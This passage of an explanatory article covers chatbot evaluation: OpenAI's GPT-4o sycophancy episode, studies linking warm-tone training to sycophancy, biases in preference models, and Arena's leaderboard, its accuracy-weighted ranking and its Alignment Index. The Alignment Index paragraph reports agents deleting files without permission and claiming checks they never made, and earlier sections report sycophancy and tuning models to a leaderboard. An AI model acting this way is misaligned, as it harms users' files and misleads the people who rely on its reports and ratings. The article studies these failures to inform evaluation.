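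OpenAI's explanation is an early account of its own mistake. OpenAI wrote that each of several changes, including changes to the chatbot's memory, "may have played a part", and it described no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. The explanation is much better evidence about the test results than about the cause, because OpenAI had little reason to invent good results while admitting that it had followed them despite warnings.

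Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a release, even when user tests looked good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even small changes. It also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction much more heavily than their immediate reactions.

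### Experiments on warmth and approval

The GPT-4o case can't show whether a pleasant manner itself makes a chatbot less accurate, because OpenAI changed several things at once. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tests this more directly. The researchers trained models on answers rewritten to sound warmer, in the tone of a trusted friend, with caring language, reassurance and validation of the person's feelings. The rewrites were supposed to preserve every factual detail, add little length and use no emojis or new formatting.

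The warmer models were less reliable and more sycophantic. If the rewriting followed its instructions, the models did not learn false facts from the new answers, and longer replies or more bullet points can't explain the results. The study doesn't show that users' ratings have the same effect, because the researchers chose the warm style themselves. But Arena's visitors seem to reward warmth, and Kadambi and colleagues found that people trust friendlier chatbots more. If both studies' findings hold generally, a warmer chatbot could be wrong more often and also be believed more often.

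Companies often use people's choices to train a preference model, which predicts which answer a person would choose and can then score answers during training. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that these models favour answers with lists, links, bold text and emojis. In its experiments, biased data making up less than 1% of the training set was enough to create a significant bias.

Singh and colleagues tested what a company gains by training on Arena's data. They trained versions of a model on the same total number of examples but changed the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test that uses prompts from the site. The data helped only to a limited extent on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has just 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how visitors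 would vote. The result is still evidence that a company can improve a model on Arena's kind of question without improving it much on other tasks, but not that the model gets worse.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. Its customers include AI laboratories, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, so Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks.

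It has also improved how it processes votes. Since September 2025, it has removed votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. In May 2026, it began correcting for a bias toward the answer on the left, which it had found in one group of votes.

The larger change is that Arena no longer relies on preference alone. In July 2026, it introduced an optional ranking that includes factual accuracy. A program extracts the claims in each answer that can be checked online, and AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each is true. Arena compares the averages for the two answers, t_A and t_B, roughly as follows:

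factual result for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_A − t_B) / T)),

where T is a constant that sets how strongly a gap in accuracy counts. It then fits one set of scores to the votes and the factual results together, with a weight of 25% on the latter by default. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false.

Arena checked more than two million claims this way. In ordinary text conversations, 87% were true. Preference and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation across models. Most of the models that visitors liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy increased, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was one of two that dropped heavily. Arena points out that a long answer full of facts can seem thorough and win a vote even if it contains more errors. The result depends on how well the AI agents check claims, but it agrees with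 what Chiang and colleagues found on a small scale in 2024, when graduate students noticed factual errors that visitors had missed.

In October 2026, Arena added the Alignment Index, which covers AI agents that carry out tasks for users. It measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task. In 90,000 sessions with 27 models, newer generations generally did better, but Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made. A user who saw only the final message could easily have given the agent a good rating.
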